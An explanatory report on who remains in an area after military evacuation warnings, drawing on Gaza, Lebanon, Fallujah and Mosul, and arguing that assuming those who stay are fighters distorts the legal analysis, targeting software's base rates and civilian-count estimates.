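# Who stays behind after evacuation warnings, and what that means for automated targeting

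## What does an evacuation warning change, and where does software come in?

On 21 October 2023 the Israeli army dropped leaflets on northern Gaza telling residents to leave at once for the south of the strip (Amnesty International, 2023). The army warned in the same leaflets that anyone who chose to stay "might be identified as an accomplice in a terrorist organization", according to the translation in Reuters' *Israel tells Gazans to move south or risk being seen as 'terrorist'*.

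The army soon distanced itself from the wording, telling Reuters that it had "no intention" of regarding people who had not left as members of the group. A spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, attributed the message to something "lost in translation", according to The Daily Beast's *Israel Tells Gaza Residents They Risk Being Identified as Terror ‘Accomplices’*. But in October 2025, defence minister Israel Katz applied the same idea to anyone who remained in Gaza City, AFP (2025) reported.

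An evacuation warning is any message telling civilians to leave an area before an attack. States wrote a duty to warn into the Hague Regulations of 1907, and armies have issued warnings in many wars since. Some people usually stay. The remaining population is everyone, civilian or fighter, still in the area after the warning expires, and a group's stay rate is the share of its members who stay. An attacker seldom knows these figures, so armies largely estimate how many civilians are left and what share of the remaining population fights, now with the help of software.

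### How armies warn, and for what purpose

In northern Gaza the Israeli army combined paper leaflets with audio messages to mobile phones. It has also sent texts and, from December 2023, published an online map that divided Gaza into hundreds of numbered blocks, so that a message could name the blocks whose residents should leave. The map helps only people who can get online and find their block number. Warnings can also be broadcast by radio. Leaflet drops and broadcasts both depend on the attacker having some control of the air or the airwaves, as William Biggerstaff of the US Naval War College points out in his essay for West Point's Lieber Institute, *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*.

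In Lebanon the Israeli army has relied heavily on social media, and a single message may concern a few buildings or a whole region. Israel National News reported that the army's Arabic-language spokesman, Avichay Adraee, told people in two southern localities to keep at least 500 metres away from marked buildings that he linked to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. On 6 March 2026 the army told residents of four named villages in the Bekaa Valley to go north, in a Telegram post archived and translated by Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm. Two days earlier it had told everyone south of the Litani River to leave immediately. That area covers about eight percent of Lebanon and is home to hundreds of thousands of people, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). On 9 June the army issued its first warning for the entire city of Tyre, according to *Residents of Lebanon's Tyre flee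 after Israel evacuation warning*, an AFP dispatch in Space War.

Other armies do the same. In October 2026 the Saudi-led coalition fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen told civilians near an oil facility in Sanaa, the Houthi-held capital, to leave, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi coalition tells Sanaa residents to flee site before operation* (2026).

What staying can reveal about a person depends a good deal on the size of the area. Most people can walk 500 metres and be home by evening. Leaving a region takes transport, money and somewhere to go. The day after the Litani message, Ramzi Kaiss of Human Rights Watch asked how older people, the sick and people with disabilities were supposed to leave "immediately". A larger area therefore probably leaves more civilians behind, for reasons unrelated to the enemy.

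According to the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which Biggerstaff quotes, the purpose of a warning is to let civilians, and the authorities in control of them, act to reduce the risk of harm. On that account, warnings are meant to help the people who receive them and were never designed to sort civilians from fighters by whether they obey.

Further rules apply when a message orders people to leave. *QA Evacuation orders in Lebanon* (2026), from the law of war centre at the Swedish organisation Diakonia, explains that a party to a conflict may not forcibly displace civilians unless the civilians' own security or imperative military reasons demand it. Even then the move must be temporary, and the evacuated people must have decent shelter, hygiene, health care, safety and food. Lawyers disagree about which messages count as orders. Diakonia uses the word for the mass messages in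 Lebanon, whereas Biggerstaff found it hard to read Israel's October 2023 call to leave northern Gaza as compulsory.

### The legal position of those who stay

The basic rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By 2010, when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published the text in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 169 states had accepted the treaty. Israel and the United States have not. The duty to warn still binds them as customary law, meaning rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Biggerstaff reports general agreement that the duty applies both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups.

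Under Article 57(2)(c), an attacker must give "effective advance warning" of any attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The exception mostly covers attacks that depend on surprise. Biggerstaff contrasts a residential building that hides small arms with a bridge. If people are warned to leave the building, the enemy will probably take the weapons out too, whereas a bridge can't be moved. To be effective, a warning has to reach people in a form they understand and leave them enough time to act on it. Diakonia, drawing on UN commissions of inquiry, adds that it should be credible and unambiguous, and should identify the area at risk and safe places to go. Biggerstaff asks for less detail, since an attacker often can't know in advance where the fighting will be.

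Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain other fighting categories. In case of doubt, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". For wars against armed groups, *Civilian person*, an entry in the ICRC's legal casebook, similarly defines a civilian as anyone who belongs neither to the state's forces nor to an organised armed group. Article 50(1) attaches no percentage to "doubt", so it provides no threshold for anyone who wants to turn the rule into a software setting.

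A civilian can still lose protection by fighting. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". If a shopkeeper fires a rocket one afternoon, soldiers may attack the shopkeeper during the firing but not the next morning at the shop, if nothing else has happened. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains that such a person remains a civilian throughout and loses protection only while taking part. In its guidance on direct participation, the ICRC applies the rule only to people who join in on an "individual, sporadic or unorganized basis". Members of an organised armed group fall outside it because they are not civilians under the casebook definition.

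An attacker may deliberately target a person in an evacuated town for belonging to a fighting force or taking a direct part in the fighting, but not for staying at home. The ICRC's *Israel and the occupied territories*, its response to the Gaza City evacuation order of October 2023, states that the law "protects all civilians, including those who remain". The ICRC also said that civilians who stay in Rafah, in the south of Gaza, "whether voluntarily or not", remain protected. In August 2025, its president repeated this about a planned mass evacuation of Gaza City and noted that many people could not comply because they were starving, sick, injured or disabled.

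Biggerstaff, a military lawyer, agrees with these humanitarian sources on this point. He writes that civilians who refuse to leave keep their immunity from deliberate attack, and that an attacker should still count them when judging whether the expected harm is excessive. In his view, whether the duty to warn was met does not depend on how people responded to the warning. The last paragraph of the treaty's Article 57 also rules out any reading of the article, including the duty to warn, that would authorise attacks on civilians. There are harder disputes about how these rules apply in practice, which this report covers later.

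Civilians who stay are still not safe, because the rule of proportionality allows an attacker to strike a military target knowing that civilians nearby will probably die, provided that the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The Israeli army's Bekaa post warned of this danger when it told residents that anyone near Hezbollah's people, facilities or weapons was risking their life, which may well be true. Its October 2023 leaflet can sound similar, but it told residents that staying could change their status as civilians, which a warning cannot do.

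An evacuation warning changes the size and make-up of an area's population, because people leave and some groups leave more readily than others. An attacker who relies on figures from before the warning will be wrong about both.

### Two questions for the software

Armies use software to judge whether a person is a fighter and, separately, to estimate how many civilians are in a building or block at the time of an attack. The second task, occupancy estimation, does not require knowing who anyone is.

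Deciding whether someone is a fighter and estimating how many civilians are present serve different legal duties. Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians, which includes deciding whether someone is a fighter. The civilian count is needed to judge proportionality and to choose weapons and methods that keep incidental harm low. Errors in the two tasks also cause harm in different ways. If software wrongly scores a man as a fighter, soldiers may aim at him. If it underestimates the number of people in a block, nobody aims at the residents, but a commander may approve a strike, or a larger bomb, that a correct figure would have ruled out.

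Sensor data alone cannot establish whether someone is a fighter or how many residents remain. A drone may show a man carrying a bag between two buildings, but how likely he is to be a fighter depends partly on what share of the people around him are fighters. A phone count may show three active phones in a block, but estimating the number of residents from that requires an assumption about how many people have dead phones or no phone. In both cases, someone has to supply a starting assumption about the remaining population, either by choosing it openly or by leaving a default in place.

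The October 2023 leaflet's assumption that those who stay are accomplices would distort both the identification of fighters and the estimate of civilians present. Suppose a family of five has stayed in its flat. Software that starts from this assumption will lean towards marking the adults as fighters, and an estimate built on it will record few or no civilians there. The family's presence, which ought to weigh against the attack, becomes a reason for it. A commander who compared the two outputs would find that they agreed, because both rest on the same assumption.

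### A mail filter, and what changes when it goes to war

Four terms recur from here on, and an ordinary junk-mail filter illustrates all of them.

A classifier is software that sorts things into categories or scores how likely each category is. A spam filter, for example, scores every message and flags the ones that look like junk. A military classifier does this with people, using the categories "fighter" and "civilian".

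For a classifier that looks for fighters, the base rate is the share of fighters among the people it looks at, before anything else is known about any one of them. When the base rate is lower, a larger share of the people it flags are flagged wrongly. The same thing happens with a junk mail filter. Suppose the filter catches all the junk but also wrongly flags one genuine message in twenty. In an inbox of 1,000 messages, half of them junk, it flags the 500 junk messages and 25 genuine ones, and the user hardly notices the mistakes. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages are junk, the same filter flags those 10 and about 50 genuine ones, so most of the mail in the junk folder is genuine.

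A spam filter that marks messages and leaves the user to delete them works like a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or estimates harm while a person authorises the attack. A filter that deletes messages without review resembles an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both can use the same classifier, and a wrong base rate distorts its scores in the same way in each. With decision support, a person could at least notice that real messages are being marked as junk. How much this helps depends on whether the person checks the junk folder and has some other way to tell real messages from junk.

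An evacuation warning changes the population that targeting software classifies. If civilians leave and every fighter stays, the base rate, meaning the share of fighters among those who remain, goes up. But fighters get the warning too, and some of them leave. Whether the base rate rises, and by how much, depends on what fraction of each group stays, which can't be inferred from the warning alone.

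Treating everyone who remains as an enemy means setting the base rate at or near one hundred percent. The classifier then makes almost no difference, because hardly any evidence about a particular person, such as old age or a wheelchair, could lower the score.

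## Who was still in Fallujah in 2004 and in southern Lebanon in 2006?

Before the assault on Fallujah, an Iraqi city on the Euphrates, in November 2004, American planners believed that the great majority of people still there were insurgents. *U.S. Marines in Battle* (McWilliams and Schlosser 2014), a history published by the Marine Corps, reports that by the end of October the Marines believed fewer than 500 civilians remained alongside 3,000 to 4,500 insurgents, which would make at least 86 percent of the people in the city fighters. In July 2006 an Israeli minister went further and called everyone in southern Lebanon a terrorist. Aid workers, reporters and the armies gathered enough evidence to test both beliefs, at least roughly.

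### The warnings and the cordon in Fallujah

American intelligence estimated Fallujah's population at between 250,000 and 350,000 in 2003. Insurgents, some local and some linked to al-Qaeda, tightened their hold on the city after US commanders called off a first assault in April 2004. Before the second assault, the Marines used leaflets and radio broadcasts to turn residents against the insurgents and to pass on a message from Iraq's prime minister, Ayad Allawi, that the government would support military action if residents did not expel them. Coalition leaflets also urged civilians to flee, and civilians had weeks to do so, according to The Washington Times (2004). Air strikes continued throughout, and McWilliams and Schlosser credit the whole campaign, including the bombing, with persuading most residents to leave. By mid-November, 222,000 people from Fallujah were sheltering in nine places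 around the city, according to the *Situation Report* (2004) from UNAMI, the UN mission in Iraq.

It is less clear what soldiers were told about the people who stayed. DAV's *Fallujah*, a web page published by an American veterans' organisation twenty years later, states that anyone who remained "would be considered enemy fighters" and that the usual strict rules of engagement no longer applied. The Marine Corps history gives a more mixed picture. On 7 November the Marines struck only 9 of about 60 preplanned targets and spared the rest because of the likely harm to civilians or their property. But Peter Newell, an army battalion commander, recalled wanting his reconnaissance troop to "shoot anything that moved" around the spot where his unit would enter the city.

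By the time the ground assault began on 8 November, many of the men still inside could no longer leave. Allawi had imposed a curfew and closed the roads, and American troops around the city had orders to let out only women, children and the elderly. The Associated Press reported this at the time, in a story that ran in The Irish Times as *US forces forcing men back into Fallujah* and, at greater length, on Fox News as *U.S. Won't Let Men Flee Fallujah*. The order covered all males aged 15 to 55, or 16 to 55 according to McWilliams and Schlosser. On 10 November, when 225 people headed south out of the city, the Marines let 25 women and children pass and forced the 200 men of military age to walk back. A few people got out by swimming the Euphrates or crossing the desert, and American troops sank boats that were ferrying people, and sometimes weapons, across the river.

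The army set up the cordon because it had received reports that insurgents would drop their weapons and mix with the refugees. An officer told the AP that "nothing" distinguished an insurgent from a civilian if neither carried a weapon. Colonel Michael Formica, who commanded the blocking force, admitted that the rule sounded "callous". He told his battalion commanders to advise people to stay in their houses, away from the windows and off the roof. The coalition had spent weeks urging civilians to leave, and its troops were now telling men who tried to leave to go home.

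A man whom soldiers found in Fallujah on 12 November might therefore have asked to leave at a checkpoint two days earlier. His presence showed that he had not left before the cordon closed, which is much weaker evidence of hostility than a free choice to stay. The cordon also changed who was in the city, because it let women, children and old people out but kept the men in. Sending men back could lower the share of fighters in the city while making its population look more like an army to anyone judging by age and sex. This would happen if, for example, six in ten people inside were fighters but only one in ten of the men at the checkpoint was.

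Women and children could be trapped too. During the first assault, in April 2004, American troops had also refused to let military-age men leave. According to a news report reproduced in Iraq Body Count's *Fallujah*, troops stopped many men who tried to leave with their families, and whole families turned back with them. Spencer and Geroux (2022), in a case study for West Point's Modern War Institute, write instead that men escorting families could leave. Practice may have differed between checkpoints or changed over the month.

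### How many civilians remained?

The Marines' figure of fewer than 500 civilians seems to have rested largely on surveillance. Drones watched Fallujah around the clock. A Marine operations officer, Jeffrey McCormack, recalled that intelligence about the southern districts showed little civilian traffic and never any children, which matched what other sources had told the Marines. American generals also showed Prime Minister Allawi video of air strikes, which convinced him that the streets were deserted. But the streets would also have looked empty if frightened families were staying indoors, as Formica later advised them to do.

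Subtracting the displaced from the original population is little help in estimating how many people stayed. If 222,000 people had left, 28,000 were unaccounted for in a city of 250,000, or 128,000 in a city of 350,000. Some of those people had gone elsewhere, including at least 5,000 who had left for Baghdad, according to the ICRC. The 100,000 difference between the two population figures is far larger than any plausible number of people left in the city.

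*Fears mount for families inside Fallujah* (Buncombe, 2004), an article in The Independent, reported an unnamed Red Cross official's estimate that up to 50,000 civilians were still in Fallujah, though it noted that most estimates were much lower. The ICRC's chief spokeswoman, Antonella Notari, said in the same article that accurate estimates were very difficult because the agency was getting only partial information. The Red Crescent, the Red Cross's sister organisation in Iraq, had not been able to cross the river into the centre. Humanitarian officials described the people left behind as too old, sick or poor to leave.

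Later accounts repeat a figure of about 200 families in Fallujah. *Information Warfare* (2004), a 1 December item on the military news site StrategyPage, described a Red Crescent census that found about 200 families, plus several hundred men who had stayed to protect their homes from looters. StrategyPage gave no source, but the number of families does come from the Red Crescent. On 25 November the agency estimated that 150 to 175 families had remained, according to an AFP story in IOL's *Fallujah families desperate for food*. The historian Cole (2004), in *Iraq and Damned Statistics*, then cited a Red Crescent spokesman who said there were fewer than 200.

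It was not a census, though. On the day of the AFP story, a single Red Crescent team had reached five families, whom Marines had found hiding in their homes. The Red Crescent's coordinator for Fallujah, Jotiar Nafaa, said the first priority was to get out into the city and find out how many people needed help. Three days later, American commanders thought their troops had searched only half of the city's roughly 50,000 houses, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US smooths way in Fallujah for Muslim relief agency*.

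The men guarding their homes are harder to trace. The nearest contemporary evidence is also in The Christian Science Monitor, which reported that Red Crescent ambulances with loudspeakers called for people in need to come outdoors and picked up 110 people, most of them men of military age. Some may have been protecting their property, and the cordon may have turned others back. Saadi, an Iraqi journalist who worked part-time for the AP, had sent his family to Baghdad and was still in Fallujah when American troops moved through the city. They held him for ten days, according to *Iraqi journalist in Fallujah tells of his time in U.S. detention*, an AP story in Northern Nevada Business Weekly.

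Even these incomplete figures show that the Marines' estimate was too low. The UN's figures for displaced people from Fallujah imply about four people to a family, and Humanitarian Practice Network's *Military action in an urban area*, by two aid coordinators in Iraq, gives figures that imply six. At those sizes, 150 to 175 families would be roughly 640 to 1,060 people. US officials also told the AP that they had detained 1,450 people and released more than 400 of them after deciding they weren't combatants. Some of those released may have belonged to the families the Red Crescent counted, but neither number includes civilians who died. In January 2005 American officers estimated that perhaps 5,000 residents had remained, according to a New York Times report quoted in Iraq Body Count's *581-670 in nine neighbourhoods of Falluja*.

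### Fighters who left with the civilians

Estimates of how many fighters remained in Fallujah fell after the assault began. The American command had expected at least 2,000 insurgents and perhaps as many as 5,000. Four days into the fighting, military sources told The Washington Times that there might have been fewer than 1,000, and some generals thought 600 or fewer. A senior defence official said that "a bunch of them sneaked out with the civilian population". Officials also suggested that there may never have been large numbers in the city, or that air strikes may already have killed up to several hundred.

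The Marine Corps history supports the idea that many insurgents had left. Intelligence reports before the battle indicated that they were moving out to attack coalition forces on the highways and in other cities. Among them were leaders who had vowed to fight to the death. Pentagon officials partly blamed the leaflets and weeks of negotiation, which had alerted insurgents as well as civilians to the coming attack. The cordon closed too late to stop those who left early.

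American commanders later counted about 1,200 insurgents killed and about 1,000 captured, according to The Washington Institute, a think tank. Together that is more than twice the revised estimate of how many had been there. Either the officials quoted in the first week had cut their estimate too far, or commanders counted some civilian men as fighters. The second possibility is hard to rule out, because The New York Times reported that Marines had collected more than 400 bodies and believed most were insurgents, although many had no identity papers. Residents who returned found the remains of relatives who had stayed.

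### Counting the dead in Fallujah

The best-documented estimate of civilian deaths, 581 to 670, comes from Iraq Body Count, which records civilian deaths in Iraq from published reports. It started from a statement by the director of Fallujah's general hospital, whose emergency team had recovered more than 700 bodies from the rubble of houses and shops. The director said that more than 550 were women and children, and that most of the few men were elderly. Iraq Body Count took "most" to mean 60 to 80 percent of the roughly 150 men, or 90 to 120, which gave a total of 640 to 670 civilians. It then subtracted 59 from the lower figure in case the count overlapped with a separate record of an attack on a clinic.

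That range leaves out 30 to 60 younger men, although nothing shows that they were fighters. It also covers only 9 of the city's 27 neighbourhoods and excludes bodies buried earlier. Iraq Body Count called it provisional. Iraq's health ministry disputed the hospital's account and claimed that very few women and children had died, but Iraq Body Count found that the ministry published no figures of its own in the next two months. An unnamed Red Cross official gave a separate estimate of at least 800 civilian deaths. The official, who had no access to the bodies, told the news agency IPS (2004) that the estimate drew on reports from residents, refugees and aid workers around the city.

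If the hospital's count is even roughly right, its team dug the bodies of more women and children out of nine neighbourhoods than the Marines had thought there were civilians in the whole city.

### What Fallujah can show about the base rate

The table works out the share of fighters under different estimates. The last two rows combine numbers from different people, because nobody gave both.

| Civilians remaining | Fighters remaining | Share who were fighters |
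|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 (Marines, in McWilliams and Schlosser) | 3,000 to 4,500 (same source) | At least 86 percent |
| About 2,000 (StrategyPage) | About 3,000 (same source) | 60 percent |
| About 5,000 (US officers, in Iraq Body Count) | 600 to 1,000 (officials, in The Washington Times) | 11 to 17 percent |
| Up to 50,000 (Red Cross official, in Buncombe) | 3,000 to 4,500 (Marines) | 6 to 8 percent or more |

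Before anyone left, even 5,000 fighters would have made up only 2 percent of a city of 250,000, so the base rate rose in all four rows. Fallujah is fair evidence that a long warning backed by bombing can raise the base rate a lot, but poor evidence for any particular value. The highest figure is the one planners had before the assault, and later evidence contradicts it more clearly than the others.

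The detainees come closest to a direct check on who stayed, because someone examined them individually. The army judged that more than one in four were not combatants, and it may not have finished screening by then. But the detainees are a poor sample of the people who stayed. Troops were less likely to detain women, children and old people, which would make the share of fighters among detainees too high, while fighters who died were never screened, which would make it too low.

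### Southern Lebanon in 2006

Israel and Hezbollah fought for 34 days in July and August 2006, and Israel told civilians in southern Lebanon to leave. On 27 July, the day after nine Israeli soldiers died in fighting there, Israel's justice minister, Haim Ramon, told the security cabinet that "Everyone in southern Lebanon is a terrorist and is connected to Hezbollah," according to The New York Sun's *Recoiling From Punishing Incursion, Israel Warns All South Lebanon*. Ramon wanted the army to use massive firepower before sending in ground troops.

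Ramon's reason, given in a television interview the same day and summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Ramon*, was that civilians in towns such as Bint Jbeil had already left or been instructed to leave, so only Hezbollah operatives remained. This treats being told to leave as equivalent to leaving, but Israel could know what it had told people without knowing how many had gone.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the Israeli military had acted on the same assumption. Its executive director, Kenneth Roth, said that Israel behaved "as if all civilians had heeded its warnings" when it knew they had not (Human Rights Watch, 2007). The organisation spent five months researching *Why They Died* (2007), its 249-page report on the war's Lebanese dead. It investigated the deaths of 510 civilians, 302 of them women and children, and 51 combatants (Impunity Watch, *Human Rights Watch publishs reports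 on 2006 war in Lebanon*). In the vast majority of the cases with civilian deaths, it found that only civilians had died and saw no evidence of a military target nearby. It also acknowledged that some civilian deaths resulted from lawful attacks.

The Israeli military replied that it had tried to prevent such deaths by urging civilians to evacuate and by refraining from strikes it knew would cause disproportionate harm. It added that the report contained inaccuracies and that the investigators had lacked classified information about how it chose targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli criticized for attacks in Lebanon war*. NGO Monitor, an Israeli group critical of human rights organisations, objected in *HRW Issues More Reports on 2006 Lebanon War* that the research relied almost entirely on unreliable eyewitnesses and ignored clear evidence that Hezbollah had used civilians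 as shields. Human Rights Watch had investigated shielding and concluded that it was not widespread.

The criticism of the witnesses matters for the count of civilians, because villagers might well conceal that a dead neighbour had fought for Hezbollah. Some of the 208 men recorded as civilians could therefore have been combatants. But the number of women and children depends much less on what witnesses said about anyone's allegiance. Even if all 208 men had been fighters, women and children would still make up 54 percent of the 561 deaths investigated. That contradicts Ramon's claim about "everyone", unless he counted children as terrorists.

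The 51 combatants were 9 percent of the deaths in the sample, but that isn't the share of combatants among the people who stayed in southern Lebanon. Human Rights Watch put the war's total at about 900 civilians among at least 1,109 Lebanese dead, which would mean roughly 19 percent of the dead were not civilians, so its sample probably included too few combatants. Both percentages cover the whole country, including places outside the warned area. The dead may also not resemble the people who stayed, because a single strike can kill a family sheltering in one house, while fighters may have had better cover. These deaths are enough to refute the idea that only fighters remained, but not to estimate what percentage of those who stayed were fighters.

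### Later warnings in Lebanon

The evidence about who stayed after Israel's 2026 warnings for the Litani area and Tyre is thin. Ramzi Kaiss asked about older, sick and disabled people, who were likely to remain, but his question didn't show how many did. AFP reported from Tyre that residents were fleeing. Calculating a stay rate would also require a count of the people still in the city, and calculating the base rate would require knowing how many of them were fighters. Without those counts, an army that treated the people who stayed as Hezbollah would be relying on Ramon's 2006 inference.

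## Who was trapped in Mosul and Raqqa?

Villagers in southern Lebanon could at least try to obey the warnings of 2006. In Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, Islamic State (IS) killed people who tried to leave, and the Iraqi government at first asked residents to stay. IS, an armed group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, had seized the city in June 2014. On 17 October 2016, Iraqi forces began an offensive to retake it, with air and artillery support from a US-led coalition. They had taken the half east of the Tigris by late January 2017, and fought for the western half from 19 February until July.

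### How Islamic State kept people in the city

From October 2016, IS rounded up thousands of people in villages around Mosul and moved them into the city's western half, according to Amnesty International's *At Any Cost* (2017). One villager said that fighters had moved 100 families, about 1,500 people, from his village alone. As Iraqi troops advanced, IS took residents with it from each contested district, crowding more and more people into a shrinking area. A painter from the al-Msherfa district counted 75 people in a house that normally held ten at most.

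IS fighters welded doors shut, laid booby traps at the ends of streets and shot people who ran. According to UNAMI's *Report on the Protection of Civilians* (2017), IS caught 63 people heading for Iraqi lines on 28 April 2017, shot all 29 men and sent the 34 women and children back to their homes. Two weeks later, fighters in another district caught 65 people, shot 36 men and again sent the rest back. On 1 June they killed at least 163 people, including women and children, in the street beside a Pepsi factory.

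American troops at Fallujah had let women and children out and turned men back, which left a higher proportion of men in the city. In these two incidents in Mosul, IS did the reverse. Some of the women and children still in the city had therefore tried to leave. A 25-year-old woman from al-Msherfa told Amnesty that she had tried four times, twice alone with her two children.

Amnesty's 151 interviewees had all escaped, so their accounts can't show how many of the people still inside wanted to leave. But UNAMI documented the same killings through its own sources, and people left in large numbers when they could. CIVIC and InterAction's *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (2017) reports that nearly 900,000 people fled after October 2016.

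### Leaflets that told people to stay

Many of the attackers' messages told civilians to stay rather than evacuate. On 13 March 2017 the Iraqi air force dropped hundreds of thousands of leaflets over western Mosul telling people not to leave home and to keep away from IS compounds. On 12 April it told them to lock their doors, avoid the windows, keep to one family per house and go down to the basement when fighting broke out. It told them to slip away only if IS used their house to attack Iraqi forces. The air force reportedly first urged people in western districts to flee through secured corridors on 25 May, seven months into the offensive. It repeated that message over the Old City on 18 June.

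Telling people to stay had some justification, since snipers covered the streets and Iraqi soldiers did reach many families in their homes. But the advice depended on residents controlling their own houses. IS fighters knocked holes through the walls between houses, came and went as they liked, and evicted families whose homes they wanted, so residents couldn't keep away from them. A 26-year-old man from the al-Jadida district told Amnesty that the warnings were "useless".

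The air force also asked some residents to hang children's clothes on the roof to mark a family home. One man did so, and a rocket hit his house anyway while he was inside with his wife and children. Another resident believed that American pilots respected the clothes and that Iraqi helicopter crews didn't.

Reading a leaflet was dangerous because IS threatened to kill anyone it caught with one. On 15 May the air force warned that Iraqi forces would target any car or motorcycle from that evening, since IS used such vehicles in its attacks. A man who had not dared to pick up the leaflet might have driven his injured son to a doctor the next day. A pilot who treated him as a fighter because he was driving would be assuming that the warning had reached every civilian. The Israeli minister Haim Ramon made a similar assumption in 2006.

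### A survey of households that stayed

The best evidence on who lived and died in Mosul during the battle comes from Lafta, Al-Nuaimi and Burnham (2018), *Injury and death during the ISIS occupation of Mosul and its liberation*. They chose 40 neighbourhoods, 25 in the east and 15 in the west, and picked a random starting house in each. Four doctors from Mosul then went door to door until they had interviewed about 30 households per neighbourhood. They worked in the east in March 2017 and in the west in late July, within weeks of the fighting. The survey covered 1,202 households with 7,559 members, and nobody refused to take part. It included only households that had been in Mosul since June 2014.

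The families reported 628 deaths, 505 of them from violence. About four in five of the 628 deaths occurred during the offensive, and the rest under IS rule. The table shows violent deaths from both periods.

| Age | Men and boys | Women and girls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 5 to 19 | 72 | 59 | 131 |
| 20 to 39 | 133 | 57 | 190 |
| 40 to 59 | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| 60 and over | 32 | 13 | 45 |
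| All ages | 312 | 193 | 505 |

Lafta and colleagues did not try to identify IS supporters, so some of the dead may have been fighters. But even if every man aged 20 to 59 in the table had fought for IS, 63 percent of the dead would still have been women, people under 20 or men 60 or older.

Air strikes killed 156 people in the western households (81 male and 75 female), more than any other cause. Gunfire killed 42 males and 25 females there, and other explosions killed 68 males and 21 females. Lafta and colleagues think men died more often because they spent more time outside. An air strike on a house kills whoever is inside, which would explain why the makeup of the air strike victims was so close to that of the households.

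The survey also gives a rough picture of who remained. In the western households, 24 percent of people were men and boys aged 15 to 49, and 35 percent were children under 15. People over 50 made up 22 percent, about twice their share of Iraq's population, and Lafta and colleagues suspect that younger people had found it easier to flee. These figures cannot give the base rate of fighters, because they describe families, and an IS fighter from abroad who died in the Old City belonged to no surveyed household.

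The survey's main weakness is that it could not interview families with no survivors. In the west, the interviewers passed 187 empty or destroyed homes while visiting 451 households, and in two neighbourhoods they passed as many such homes as they entered households. They had also dropped the worst-damaged areas from the sample. Both problems probably make the death count too low. However, relatives who had split up may have reported some deaths twice, and families could mistake artillery for an air strike. Lafta and colleagues declined to scale their figures up to the whole city because nobody knew how many people had been living there.

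Counts of the dead differ widely. UNAMI recorded 2,521 civilians killed in Mosul and the surrounding province, including people executed by IS, and called this an absolute minimum. Airwars estimated that Iraqi and coalition attacks on western Mosul might have killed as many as 5,805 civilians in four months. By late October 2017, Iraq's Civil Defence Corps had recovered 1,642 civilian bodies from the rubble, all but three of them in the west. The corps said it collected only civilians and left IS bodies to other city agencies, so someone had to judge at each ruin which of the dead had been fighters, much as the Marines had done in Fallujah.

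The coalition had accepted responsibility for far fewer deaths. Its own reviews found credible reports of 295 civilians killed, while UNAMI had recorded 490 deaths from air strikes during the battles for the two halves of the city. Some of those strikes were Iraqi, and UNAMI usually couldn't tell whose aircraft had dropped a bomb. The reporter Azmat Khan and The New York Times later obtained the Pentagon's assessments of such reports through freedom of information requests and lawsuits, and Airwars has been matching them with its own records.

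### The house in al-Jadida

UNAMI counted 461 civilians killed by air strikes in west Mosul and 29 in the east. One reason for the difference was that soldiers of Iraq's elite Counter Terrorism Service (CTS) could call in coalition aircraft when they came under fire in the west. The CTS had advanced through the east largely without close air support, and confidential sources told Amnesty that 4,000 to 6,000 of its 8,000 troops were killed or wounded there.

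The deadliest strike of the campaign hit al-Jadida, in Mosul, on 17 March 2017. Brigadier General Matthew Isler reconstructed it for the US military in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017).

The CTS had held the same front line in the district for three days, facing 35 to 40 IS fighters. Its soldiers watched the area continuously and could see the house that the coalition later bombed. Coalition surveillance crews saw IS throw families out of their homes nearby. A well-known neighbour invited those families into his house, and between 101 and 137 people sheltered on the lower two floors. Neither the soldiers nor the surveillance crews saw them go in. IS knew they were there, and its fighters warned the man next door to take his family north by the morning of 17 March.

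The CTS attacked at about seven that morning, and two snipers fired on its soldiers from the second floor of the house. Iraqi battalion and brigade commanders approved a request for an air strike. Staff at the coalition's strike cell in Erbil checked the intelligence on enemy forces and past reports of civilians in the area. The officer in charge chose a 500-pound guided bomb with a delayed fuse, expecting it to affect only the second floor. Later analysis supported this, finding that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than a fifth of the house.

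The bomb hit at 8:24, and the house collapsed. Isler concluded that it had set off explosives IS had stored at the back of the second floor, and that these had at least four times the bomb's explosive weight. The blast killed the two snipers, 101 civilians in the house and four next door. Witnesses and reporters placed another 36 people in the building, but Isler could not establish what had happened to them.

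Residents dispute much of this. Before the investigation ended, American officials had suggested that IS might have forced people into the house. Seven witnesses told the Associated Press that families chose it because it seemed safe, according to Fox News' *House packed with families became death trap in Iraq's Mosul*. Isler also found that the families went in voluntarily, although UNAMI's sources said that IS had used force.

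The same witnesses said that IS had planted no explosives in the house and that they had seen no fighters shooting from the roof. Ali Zanoun, who survived five days under the rubble and lost more than 20 relatives, told the AP in a story carried by The Hindu that there had never been armed men inside. After Isler's findings came out, several residents repeated these denials in an AP report carried by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

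The physical evidence favours Isler's account of the explosives. Experts found residue that did not match the bomb's contents, and the crater was at the back of the house, away from where the bomb had entered. Families sheltering downstairs might not have known what was stored above them. Their testimony about the snipers is harder to dismiss, though two men could have crossed from a neighbouring house through a hole in the wall without the families noticing.

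The number of dead is also uncertain. UNAMI learned that rescuers had recovered 162 bodies at the site, but it couldn't tell whether all of them had died on 17 March or whether strikes over the next few days had killed some. Local officials and witnesses put the toll as high as 240, Reuters reported in The Express Tribune (2017).

### Why the house looked empty

Isler concluded that the officer who approved the strike "could not have predicted" that civilians were in the house. He did not explain how observers could have watched the building for three days and missed more than a hundred people going in, but he reported that IS fighters moved between buildings unseen through holes in the walls. Residents elsewhere in western Mosul told Amnesty they also used such holes, so the families may have entered that way.

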